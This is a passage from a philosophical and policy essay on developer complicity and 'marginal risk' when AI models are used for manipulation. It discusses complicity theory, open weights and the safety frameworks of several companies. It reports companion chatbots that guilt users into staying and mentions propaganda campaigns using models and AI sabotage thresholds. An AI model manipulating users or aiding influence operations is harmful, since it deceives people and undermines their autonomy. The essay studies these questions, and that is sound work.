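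A superfluous release can still be wrong for other reasons. Nefsky limits her question to harms that people can still prevent together, and she doesn't deny that other moral considerations matter.

### The claim of the person manipulated

One such consideration is what people owe to the targets of manipulation. Each of us has a claim against every other person that they not deceive us, which is different from a claim that there be less deception in the world. A fraudster who cheats a pensioner breaks his own duty to her and owes her the money back, even if another fraudster was about to call her.

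According to this reply, each assassin wronged the victim by violating his right not to be shot. That conclusion doesn't depend on what would otherwise have happened to him or on who belongs to which group.

It also makes saturation much less important. Someone who believes a rumour from one fake account may be no worse off if she would have believed it from another, but the first account still deceived her.

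The reply is weaker when a contribution does nothing to anyone in particular. If a torturer presses a button that makes no difference to how any victim feels, it is hard to say whose right he violates. Nefsky argues that collective harms raise the same problem for several moral theories that don't judge acts by their consequences as for those that do. A post that nobody reads deceives nobody, and one that leaves a million readers imperceptibly worse informed may not give any of them much reason to complain. A long private conversation designed to deceive one person is a much clearer wrong, and persuasive models are unusually good at conversation.

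The claim can't be absolute either. The poisoned man presumably had a right that the bystander not kill him, yet Parfit thinks the bystander should have killed him, since the man was about to die anyway and the bystander could save someone else. Anyone who agrees must accept that a right can be overridden when its holder loses almost nothing and another person gains a great deal. So what would have happened anyway may affect the strength of a claim, even if it doesn't cancel it.

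### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams's 1973 story about George, a chemist, is a harder test, because the harm would come about through other people. George can take a job researching weapons he opposes. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find other work. If he turns the job down, it will go to a man who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

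Anyone who judges acts only by their consequences should tell George to accept. Williams thought that reaching this answer so easily shows that their theory leaves something out. His explanation concerns George more than the victims. He argued that each of us has a special responsibility for what we ourselves do, and that it attacks George's integrity to demand that he set aside his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans make that useful.

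The potential victims' claims do little to support a refusal. People whom the weapons might kill have a claim against whoever would use them, but George will not gas anyone. If the potential victims could advise him, they would presumably tell him to take the job, because a reluctant chemist would make less progress than an enthusiastic one. They could hardly complain that he had wronged them by following their advice. If George should refuse, it must be for another reason, such as his integrity or a duty not to help people commit wrongs.

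A careful developer could similarly argue that people at risk of manipulation would rather have it in the market than a reckless company. This might be true if its safeguards stop campaigns that the reckless company would serve and those campaigns can't go elsewhere. But if the replacement would be just as careful, the targets have no reason to prefer either company, and the developer can't claim to be releasing its model for their sake. Williams's own argument fits the developer's employees better than the company. An engineer whose manager asks her to make a model more persuasive may have convictions like George's, and she may know that a colleague would do the work if she refused.

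### Whether the claim reaches the developer

If a company secretly made its chatbot argue against its users' political views, as Kalla did in his experiment, the company itself would be manipulating them. They would have a claim against the company, and the fact that they could have found an equally manipulative chatbot elsewhere would not excuse it.

When a user manipulates someone, that person's claim is primarily against the user. It extends to the developer only if people also have a claim against others helping to deceive them, which depends on how far anyone is responsible for other people's wrongs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, English and American law often releases someone from liability if another person later commits a deliberate wrong. This rule would favor a developer that published its model's weights a year before a scammer downloaded them.

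It is less suitable for a company whose servers generate each lie as the scammer requests it, because the company is still contributing while the fraud takes place. Such a company is more like a call centre whose staff read out a client's false script. The staff themselves deceive the victim, and it would be strange to say that they didn't wrong her just because another call centre would have taken the contract. But the comparison is fair only if the company knows, or could easily find out, what the scammer is doing.

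## Complicity in what users of the model do

Most people who run covert campaigns buy access to a model, as anyone can, and do the deceiving themselves, without showing the developer their script. If the developer shares responsibility for the deception, it is through complicity, meaning blameworthy involvement in someone else's wrong. Someone who draws a bank's floor plan for a friend, knowing that the friend means to rob it, doesn't commit the robbery, but prosecutors can charge him with aiding and abetting it, as Katz (2023) explains in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*.

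Philosophers disagree about whether an accomplice to a robbery is complicit because he joined in it or because he helped with it. The answer matters greatly for a company that helps millions of customers but joins in hardly any of their projects.

### Joining in

Christopher Kutz defends the first view in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden, in which hundreds of planes took part. The firestorm would probably have been as bad if any one crew had stayed on the ground, but Kutz still holds each crew member accountable for it. By his Complicity Principle, which Collins and de Haan (2021) quote in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, people are accountable for the harm they do together "independently of the actual difference" each of them makes.

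For Kutz, complicity depends on a participatory intention, the intention to do one's part in something a group does together. The members' ideas of the shared goal must overlap sufficiently, and each must act in order to contribute to it. If one friend buys the wine for a picnic and another buys the cheese, each can say "we did it", and so can each bomber. Nobody has to like the goal. A bomber who opposes the raid but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge still intends to do his part.

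In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that even superfluous help can make someone an accomplice. He discusses a New Zealander named Larkin, who overheard men at a party talking about robbing a liquor store and, without telling them, decided to stand watch outside. The burglary was over by the time he arrived, so the appeal court convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had arrived in time, he would have been an accomplice, even if the burglars never knew he was there and he never had to warn them.

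John Gardner argues against Kutz in *Complicity and causality* that nobody can take part in another person's wrong without making some difference to it. But if Kutz is right, the existence of ten rival models is no defence for a developer that means to take part in a campaign.

A developer that sells to everyone seldom means to join in its users' wrongdoing. Katz thinks a shopper who buys a slave-made dress from a large chain doesn't join in the chain's wrongdoing, because she wants a dress, while the chain's employees want to sell dresses at a profit. The same reasoning applies to the developer, though it is the seller rather than the buyer. It wants subscribers, while a manipulation campaign using its model wants people in a certain town to stay at home on election day, and neither has to know or share the other's goal.

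Rival developers don't act jointly merely by selling similar models, either. In *Problematic Accountability*, a later chapter of his book, Kutz accepts that the usual basis for his principle is missing when a harm such as pollution results from many people's uncoordinated behaviour. Collins and de Haan would blame each contributor to such a harm only for its own portion, but for more than that if the contributors shared intentions, influenced each other or knew what the others were doing. They contrast a looter who slips into shops that others have already broken into with one who runs ahead, yelling that the street is ripe for looting. A developer whose release sets off a race is more like the second looter.

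Some developers could still have a participatory intention. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who works on a technology that the military will probably use for weapons. The Defense Department funds her work, and Kutz argues that her work makes sense only as part of the department's project, whatever she tells herself. A developer that accepted a propaganda ministry's contract to fine-tune a model for foreign audiences would be in her position or a worse one.

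Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that Kutz relies too much on psychology here, since some people deceive themselves so well that they could easily believe they only work in a lab. She would ask instead whether people's descriptions of their roles are coherent, given the practices they take part in. By that test, a company couldn't call itself a neutral supplier of text if its sales staff were showing political consultants how to run five hundred fake voters from one account.

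### Helping from outside

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, think Kutz overlooks a simpler way of being complicit, which is to contribute to a wrong without joining in it. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. Lepora and Goodin set three conditions for complicity. The contribution must be neither involuntary nor accidental, and the contributor must know, or be at fault for not knowing, both that she is contributing and that the act she contributes to is wrong. Someone who meets these conditions has to justify her contribution, though she may be able to do so.

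A developer that sells to everyone can easily meet all three conditions, even if it doesn't want any customer's propaganda to succeed. It releases its model on purpose, and now that companies have published reports of propagandists using their models, it almost certainly knows that some of its customers may do the same.

Not all criminal courts accept such a low standard. Kutz wrote in 2007 that in Britain an accomplice only had to know that his act would tend to help a crime, while the dominant American rule required him to act with the purpose of helping. A guide from Just Security also says that knowledge alone is typically not enough for aiding and abetting. A developer could therefore be morally complicit in a campaign without being criminally liable in the United States, though it might still have to pay damages. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper, suggests that a developer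 who negligently builds a tool that is so easy to exploit may be partly liable for what a malicious user does with it.

According to Lepora and Goodin, how much blame a complicit person deserves depends on four factors. The first is how bad the wrong itself is, as distinct from the wrongdoer's character or guilt. For example, if Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, Jim does the worse thing, but Sam deserves more of the blame because Jim acts under duress.

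The second factor, responsibility, covers the three conditions above. If any one of them is entirely missing, responsibility is zero, and so is the blame. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint helps the robbers but isn't to blame.

The third factor is the extent of the contribution. A contribution counts for more if the wrong depends on it, if few choices or accidents lie between it and the wrong, if nobody can undo it, and if the contributor helped plan the wrong.

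Finally, there is shared purpose, the degree to which the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, writes the whole formula out as:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Shared purpose is added at the end of the formula, so a small contribution doesn't shrink it. Suppose two suppliers, each with a responsibility of 1, help with a wrong whose badness is 8. One is indifferent to the wrong, and the other supports it to a degree of 3. If each makes a contribution of 0.5, the indifferent supplier scores 4 and the supporter 7. If competitors then offer the same thing and each supplier's contribution falls to 0.05, the indifferent supplier's score drops by 90%, to 0.4, while the supporter's drops by only about half, to 3.4. These numbers are invented, and Lepora and Goodin offer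 the formula as an aid to decisions, not as a way of measuring guilt.

### How central one model is

The part of the contribution that depends most on rivals is its centrality, as Lepora and Goodin call it. Centrality is the share of the possible ways the wrong could come about, each weighted by its probability, in which the contribution is necessary. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit a man's heart at the same moment, none of their shots was necessary. But each would have been necessary if the other three guns had jammed, so each shot has some centrality. Lepora and Goodin assess centrality by what people could expect when they acted, not by what happened afterwards.

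Suppose a campaign wants to spread a false report of violence at polling stations and could use this developer's model. Several rivals have models that would each work just as well. Each rival has some chance of refusing or catching the campaign, independently of the others. The campaign needs the developer's model only if every rival refuses or catches it.

| Rivals with an equally good model | Centrality if each has a 50% chance of refusing | Centrality if each has a 90% chance of refusing |
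|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% |

The model makes almost no difference to whether the campaign goes ahead if the developer's ten rivals have weak safeguards, but the campaign depends on it more than a third of the time if they have strong ones. A developer without safeguards therefore becomes more complicit as its rivals improve theirs, even if it changes nothing itself.

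The 0.1% estimate also depends on rivals refusing independently of each other, which they may not do. If there is a 10% chance that a new law or a shared blocklist makes all ten rivals refuse the campaign, centrality is about 10%, a hundred times higher. But a single equally good open-weight model would bring centrality to nearly zero for any campaign able to run it, because nobody could stop the campaign from downloading it.

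Rivals' models may also be usable but not quite as good. Lepora and Goodin say that centrality depends on both the size of a contribution and the chance that it is necessary, so a partial loss from switching to a rival's model should count in part. On this measure, the replacement rate of about 0.75 estimated earlier for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives it a centrality of about 25%.

#### What saturation leaves untouched

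A flattened response curve also lowers a developer's centrality if the wrong is the total damage from all the campaigns. On the flattening curve used earlier, one of ten developers could prevent only 0.9 of 90.9 units of damage by withdrawing, so about 1% of the damage depends on that developer.

The other three factors don't decrease. The total damage is just as bad. The developer still acts voluntarily, and by pointing out how many campaigns already use such models, it shows that it knows what people do with them. Any purpose it shares with those campaigns is also unaffected, since it may support them just as strongly when the supply of manipulation is already large.

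Saturation can make a single campaign's deception less bad, since one more lie does little to people whom other campaigns have already misled. But the developer's model may be central to that deception. The developer can discount either the badness of one campaign's lies or its own share in the total damage from all campaigns, but multiplying the two discounts together would count the same saturation twice.

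Centrality is only one part of the contribution, and the summary of the formula doesn't specify how to combine the parts. Multiplying them would make the whole contribution negligible when centrality is 0.1%, however directly the developer's servers take part in the deception, while averaging them could still leave a substantial contribution. A developer whose model has many substitutes would prefer multiplication. But multiplication seems too generous in extreme cases, because it would almost completely excuse a company that knowingly wrote a fraudster's messages if ten other companies would have done the same.

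### Benefiting the wrongdoer

Some people think that supporting wrongdoers makes us complicit, as when a shopper's money goes to a factory farm. Budolfson argues that this explanation fails for the same reason as expected-harm reasoning. If slack in the supply chain absorbs the purchase of one chicken, so that no more chickens suffer, it also absorbs the effect on the farm's revenue. The shopper then hasn't benefited the farm, so benefiting it can't be what makes her complicit.

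A developer could similarly defend itself by arguing that a propagandist is no better off for buying its model if an equally good one was available elsewhere at the same price.

Katz replies that support doesn't have to make a difference. In his example, the chain would stop selling slave-made dresses if fewer than 10,000 people bought them, but a million do. One more sale changes nothing, but the buyer still adds to the chain's revenue, unlike someone who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind the shop. By the test courts use for merging fires, the buyer contributes to the outcome without changing it.

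This reply implies that the shopper is only slightly complicit, and Katz admits that slight complicity may not count for much. If she could buy an equally nice fair-trade dress for the same price, she should. If the fair-trade dress cost three times as much and she were struggling to support a family, buying the slave-made one might not be wrong, all things considered. If she could afford the fair-trade dress by giving up some pleasures, Katz leans towards thinking she should buy it.

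Katz therefore looks for reasons to avoid complicity that don't depend on the size of the contribution. One is integrity, since a person who believes slavery is monstrous lives at odds with that belief when she buys its products. Another is respect for the victims. Katz imagines Bahani, who works at the only knife shop in town and sells a knife to a customer who is plainly about to go on a stabbing spree. Bahani contributes a great deal to the stabbings, but he also shows that he doesn't care enough about the people who may die. If there were ten other knife shops on the street, his contribution would be far smaller, but it is hard to see why his attitude would be any better.

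Katz thinks the disrespect in a very small contribution is closer to giving offence than to a clear moral wrong. This seems too mild for a company that has read a complaint about a particular fraud and keeps serving the customer behind it. Unlike the shopper, who never deals with the slaveholder, the company deals directly with the fraudster.

That directness also weakens Budolfson's objection, because there is no slack between a developer and a campaign that uses its servers. The campaign benefits by however much worse off it would have been using something else. If Iranian propagandists chose Claude because it worked better for them than the free alternatives, Claude helped them by that difference.

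Even if the campaign gains nothing from choosing this model over another, the developer gains revenue that would otherwise have gone to a rival. Revenue can affect two of Lepora and Goodin's factors, though it isn't one itself. A large account gives the developer a reason to find out what the customer is doing, which makes ignorance harder to excuse. Some ways of charging also create a shared purpose. A developer that charged for each voter persuaded would earn money only if the deception worked, whereas one that sells subscriptions earns the same whether or not the campaign fools anyone.

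### The three options compared

The developer in the running case can withhold its model, release it with identity checks and monitoring, or release it as it is. The table applies if the developer runs the model on its own servers and doesn't seek out manipulators as customers.

| | Withhold | Release with safeguards | Release as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | None, as it contributes nothing | Low for campaigns that good checks would miss | High, because it could have checked |
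| Centrality | None | Low, and only for campaigns that get through | Low beside lax rivals, high beside careful ones |
| Closeness to the wrong | None | Close, but it can cut campaigns off | Close for as long as each campaign lasts |
| Shared purpose | None | None | None, unless its income depends on the deception |
| Degree of complicity | None | Slight | Slight to serious |

Withholding the model is the only option that avoids complicity altogether, but it isn't necessarily the best one. Lepora and Goodin developed their account partly with humanitarian work in mind, including the work of aid agencies in Rwandan refugee camps controlled by perpetrators of the genocide. They hold that contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve some greater good. But they think people who do so should admit that they are contributing to a wrong rather than plead pure intentions.

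A developer can use this defence for a release with safeguards if the model does enough good. But the defence is weaker than an aid agency's, because most of the developer's honest users could turn to one of its ten rivals, while refugees may have nobody else to feed them.

#### Knowledge and safeguards

At one extreme, the developer, like a telephone company, knows only that an unknown fraction of its users probably intend harm. At the other, a researcher has sent it a list of accounts that belong to a covert network, and it leaves them open. The developer's responsibility is much greater in the second case, even though the supply of manipulation is the same in both.

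A developer can't keep its responsibility low by refusing to look. Lepora and Goodin count ignorance as culpable if the person could have found out and should have tried. *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026), a philosophical paper about people harmed by their relationships with chatbots, holds AI companies morally responsible partly because they can monitor how people use their products after release. They can also monitor for users who deceive other people. Monitoring reduces users' privacy, and a developer that reads fewer conversations for that reason has a better excuse than one that never considered the question. But it could still look for networks of accounts that post in coordination, which may not require reading private conversations.

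Safeguards are harder to justify if every blocked campaign moves to a rival. The developer then becomes less complicit without making anyone safer, and its honest customers face identity checks. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences would call this a waste. Katz's reasons of integrity and respect still favour the checks, at least when the burden on honest users is small. Those reasons alone would probably not justify checks that drove away a large share of the model's honest users. More burdensome safeguards have to be justified by their effect on campaigns that would not find an equally good model elsewhere.

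#### Open weights

Publishing the model's weights makes the developer less complicit in one way, though more complicit in others. The developer's contribution is further from the wrong because someone else has to download the model, perhaps retrain it, and decide to run a campaign with it. Lepora and Goodin think responsibility weakens as more choices and chance events separate an act from the wrong.

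But the developer can't take the contribution back, and it chose to give up the chance to detect particular manipulation campaigns. Built-in refusals are a weak excuse, since the developer knows users can train them away.

How central a model is to a manipulation campaign depends on whether the campaign needs it. A campaign that every hosted service has banned can use only open-weight models. The first open model with a given persuasive power is necessary to every such campaign that would have failed with a weaker one. If five equally good open models already exist, a sixth is necessary to hardly any. The argument that others supply the same thing is therefore weakest for the first open release, which makes later ones redundant, and strongest for a late one.

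### When the product manipulates its own users

All of this assumes that someone other than the developer commits the wrong, which is not always true. *Virtual Intelligence and the Accountability Chain*, a newsletter essay, describes a study of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. In more than a third of the farewells studied, the chatbot tried to stop the user from leaving, for instance by appealing to guilt or hinting that the conversation was incomplete. In a follow-up experiment with more than 3,000 adults, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to fourteen times. The users who stayed longest reported anger, not enjoyment.

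A company that runs such a chatbot commits the wrong itself and isn't an accomplice, because there is no other wrongdoer for it to help. It is like the bank robber rather than the person who drew the floor plan. Centrality doesn't apply here, because it measures how much someone else's wrong depends on a contribution.

A company that trains a model to keep people talking could unintentionally end up with one that generates pleas for them to stay. Until someone notices, the company is at most negligent. Once it learns from its own tests that the pleas work and keeps the feature, it has chosen to manipulate its users.

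*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that developers may owe a duty of care to users whom they have encouraged to rely on them. A developer breaches this duty if it could detect a growing pattern of harm but doesn't, "whether or not the harm to the user was preventable". The paper also points out that a developer could choose a design that makes such patterns impossible to detect and give privacy as its main reason. If the duty exists, a company can't answer a lonely user's complaint by showing that she would have become just as dependent on a competitor's chatbot, though that might affect how much compensation it owes her.

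Many products fall between the two cases. A small firm may build a companion app on a large developer's model and instruct the model to plead with users who try to leave. The firm is then the principal wrongdoer, and the developer is again a supplier with rivals. But the developer is unusually close to the wrongdoing for a supplier, because the firm's instructions pass through the developer's servers with every conversation. It could discover the instruction to plead by reading a single prompt.

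## How companies and regulators use marginal risk

When AI companies and regulators discuss whether a model's dangers should count against its release, they usually ask about its marginal risk, the risk that it adds. They seldom talk about overdetermination or complicity. The marginal risk depends on the baseline, the state of the world with which they compare the release. So far, the companies have mostly chosen that baseline themselves.

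### An argument about open models

The best-known statement of the idea comes from a dispute about open-weight models. Researchers had warned that people could use these models to build bioweapons or spread disinformation, and the US government had ordered a report on their benefits and risks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, objected that most of this research didn't show what open models changed. A model that explains some dangerous piece of biology may add little risk if Wikipedia explains it too. They proposed six steps for assessing any particular kind of misuse:

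1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters and laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

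Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. For disinformation, they chose the 2023 cost analysis of influence operations discussed earlier. That study identified the threat clearly, stated its assumptions, and gave evidence that language models make propaganda cheaper to write. But it didn't examine whether propagandists need more content, whether the content influences anyone, or how well the platforms' defences work. It also left out distribution costs, such as maintaining fake accounts, which Kapoor and colleagues expected to exceed the cost of writing. Later evidence on attention suggests they were right about distribution.

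Kapoor and colleagues found only that the study hadn't shown how much open models add to disinformation, which doesn't mean that the models add little. Their method can also reveal a large marginal risk. For example, they judged that open image models had made it much easier to create fake sexual images of real people, and that good defences would be hard to find. They also warned that their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits and it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet.

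The term's meaning has since shifted. The second of the six steps describes a world without open models, so the framework measures the risk that open models add as a group. Companies that talk about marginal risk today often mean the risk their next model adds to a world that already contains their rivals' models. These two amounts can differ greatly. On the flattening curve used earlier, ten developers together add 90.9 units of harm, while the tenth adds 0.9.

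### Anthropic's policy on competitors

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy for catastrophic risks. The company committed to pausing if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how an exception based on competitors' actions grew. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version onwards, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

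Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. The old policy started from strong future safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker future safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards it already had.

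Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective July 2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on several developers, and if one of them stopped while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The policy also distinguishes total risk, which Anthropic calls absolute risk, from marginal risk. Every three to six months, Anthropic has to publish a report that assesses the absolute risk remaining after its safeguards. It has to admit when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to what other developers' models already pose. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk analysis, it must also:

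- describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- explain how this comparison affected its decision
- set out the benefits of going ahead
- report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the marginal analysis plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve the report.

Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" implies a replacement rate close to 1. This assumption is reasonable for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but less so for models that run on their owners' servers.

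An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
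| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

A rival's release can therefore end Anthropic's obligation to delay. Anthropic says it may also pause in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

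Anthropic sets no threshold for persuasion in this policy. The thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might carry out sabotage, and automated research. Anthropic leaves less catastrophic harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. Claude models have ranked first in two comparisons of persuasiveness, but the policy does not require Anthropic to report how much its models add to the manipulation that other models make possible.

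### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused the same harm as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of about 2021. Because the test uses those earlier tools as its baseline, a rival's release in 2026 doesn't make a danger any less new.

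OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient. If another developer releases a model with a dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. The company's leaders make the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

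The condition that OpenAI must stay more protective limits a race to the bottom. If two companies followed this rule, neither could use the other to justify becoming the less careful of the two. But if a third company didn't follow it, both could lower their safeguards to just above that company's level.

The first version of the framework included persuasion, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025 (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria and that many of its risks need society-level solutions. It didn't say which criterion persuasion fails. "Net new" seems an unlikely candidate, since nobody in 2021 could hold thousands of expert conversations at once for almost no money. Severity is the more obvious obstacle, because a manipulated election needn't kill anyone. If so, OpenAI excluded persuasion because it does too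 little harm in total, not because others would do the harm anyway.

OpenAI says it handles persuasion in other ways, by prohibiting the use of its products to manipulate political views and by investigating influence operations. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that no social response could cope with the most extreme level described in OpenAI's earlier framework. On this view, OpenAI should keep measuring persuasion so that it notices when models are approaching that level.

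In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework, so these rules may soon change. In September, OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds to classify a new model, according to its *Path to Astra*.

Meanwhile, new rules in California and the European Union have led OpenAI to address manipulation again. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with them. Harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, is one of the framework's four categories of risk and the only one without tiers of increasing danger. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. Monitoring can catch a campaign, but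 OpenAI can't use it to learn before release how much more useful the new model will be to a campaign than the models it could already use.

### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The word "additional" implies a comparison, but the threshold doesn't specify the baseline. The same model could count as adding severe harm compared with a world without chatbots, but very little compared with a world that already has ten similar models.

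The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning those that could spread widely and affect health, safety, rights or society. A code of practice explains how they can comply. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises the code's definition of harmful manipulation as helping people to strategically distort behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or important decision-makers with persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

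This definition fits influence operations much better than OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths. It also describes the harm without considering how much of it other models make possible. In its framework for complying with these rules, OpenAI says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. Its criteria for accepting risk make no exception when a rival has already released something similar. But OpenAI decides what level is acceptable, and it hasn't set one for manipulation.

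| Rules | Baseline | Who chooses it | Effect of a rival's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The best models of 2023 for new kinds of weapons; rivals' current models in a marginal risk analysis | Anthropic | Can end a commitment to delay, and can support a decision to go ahead if Anthropic discloses the reasoning |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The tools of 2021 for deciding what to track; rivals' current models for judging safeguards | OpenAI | Can justify weaker safeguards, under conditions |
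| OpenAI's governance framework | The tools of 2021 for chemical and biological weapons; none for manipulation | OpenAI | None stated |

Both companies therefore use a fixed baseline to decide whether some capabilities are dangerous, and a moving one to decide what to do about them. They can also revise their rules at any time. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions of its policy up to May 2026, four of them from 2026.

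### The case for marginal risk

The strongest practical reason to consider marginal risk is that one company's restraint may achieve very little if campaigns can switch to another model. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed by July 2026, describes the same problem in AI research, warning that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

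Anthropic argues that a responsible developer that fell behind its rivals would lose its ability to do safety research. This loss matters only if the rivals wouldn't do the same research.

Measuring marginal risk also produces better evidence. Without a baseline, almost any tool looks dangerous. A word processor helps propagandists write, and a translation program helps them reach foreign readers, but few people think withdrawing either would do much good. An evaluator who asks what a model changes can direct safeguards to the uses where they'll make a difference. For persuasive models, that might mean focusing less on articles, which earlier models could already write, and more on long private conversations.

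Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic had kept its promise to pause along with the exception for competitors, it would have been tempted to claim that its models added little risk even when this was false. They think it better to drop a promise that the company wouldn't keep and explain the decision openly. But the temptation remains, because a low estimate of marginal risk still helps Anthropic justify going ahead. It now has to publish the comparison, though, and others can dispute it.

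### How small increases accumulate

Suppose ten companies each release one model in turn, and each model raises the total risk by 1% of its level at the time. Each company truthfully reports that its release adds 1%. After all ten releases, the total has risen by about 10.5%, because each increase builds on the ones before it (1.01^10 ≈ 1.105). The first company then starts work on its next model and takes this higher level as its baseline.

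| Rounds of ten releases | Total risk, starting from 100 | Increase that each company reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.5 | 1% |
| 5 | 164.5 | 1% |
| 7 | 200.7 | 1% |
| 10 | 270.5 | 1% |

The risk doubles in seven rounds, even though no single release raises it by more than 1%. Each company includes the others' earlier releases in its baseline, and its own release then raises the baseline for the others. The total risk rises faster with every round, unlike the total from a saturated harm, but the marginal figure does not reflect this.

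A company can also make any increase in risk look small by splitting it across releases. Instead of releasing one model that raises the risk by 5%, it can release five successive versions that each raise it by just under 1%. OpenAI's rule about rivals has a similar weakness, because the test is whether a single adjustment meaningfully increases the overall risk. Ten companies could each make an adjustment that passes this test, even if the ten adjustments together increase the risk meaningfully.

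The example assumes that every release adds to the risk. A model that only matches its rivals may add almost nothing, as the experiments on persuasion suggest. But companies aim to beat their rivals. If ten companies take turns releasing the most persuasive model, each 1% more persuasive than the last, the best available model becomes 10.5% more persuasive every round. Nobody knows whether persuasiveness is rising nearly this fast, or how much harm would result if it were.

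#### When a catastrophe is overdetermined

Critics of marginal risk sometimes argue that there are too few leading developers for any of them to make a negligible contribution. If there are between three and ten, depending on how one counts, each should account for between a tenth and a third of the total risk, and even a tenth of a serious risk of human extinction is far too much.

This calculation can go badly wrong when more than one developer could cause the harm independently. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone, but only a 10% chance of making it safe by then. The first such AI determines whether everyone survives, because a safe one would stop any dangerous ones that came later.

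| Developers | Chance that someone builds such an AI | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, about a tenth of an equal share. Most of the danger arrived with the first.

The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the individual risks being very high, so that they overlap. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 2.97%, and the last developer would add 0.98 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the total. Similarly, suppose two laboratories each had a 1% chance per month of accidentally starting a pandemic. It would be outrageous for one to excuse its poor security by pointing to the other's, and marginal risk doesn't support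 that excuse, because the second laboratory nearly doubles the danger.

Even when risks overlap, the small figure of 2.9 points depends on treating the other two developers' plans as fixed. All three developers could cite it to justify continuing, which would lead to an 89% chance of disaster. The figure also excludes the possibility that two developers could have agreed to stop more easily than three. A third developer may therefore do more damage by making an agreement less likely than by adding another dangerous project.

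### Remedies

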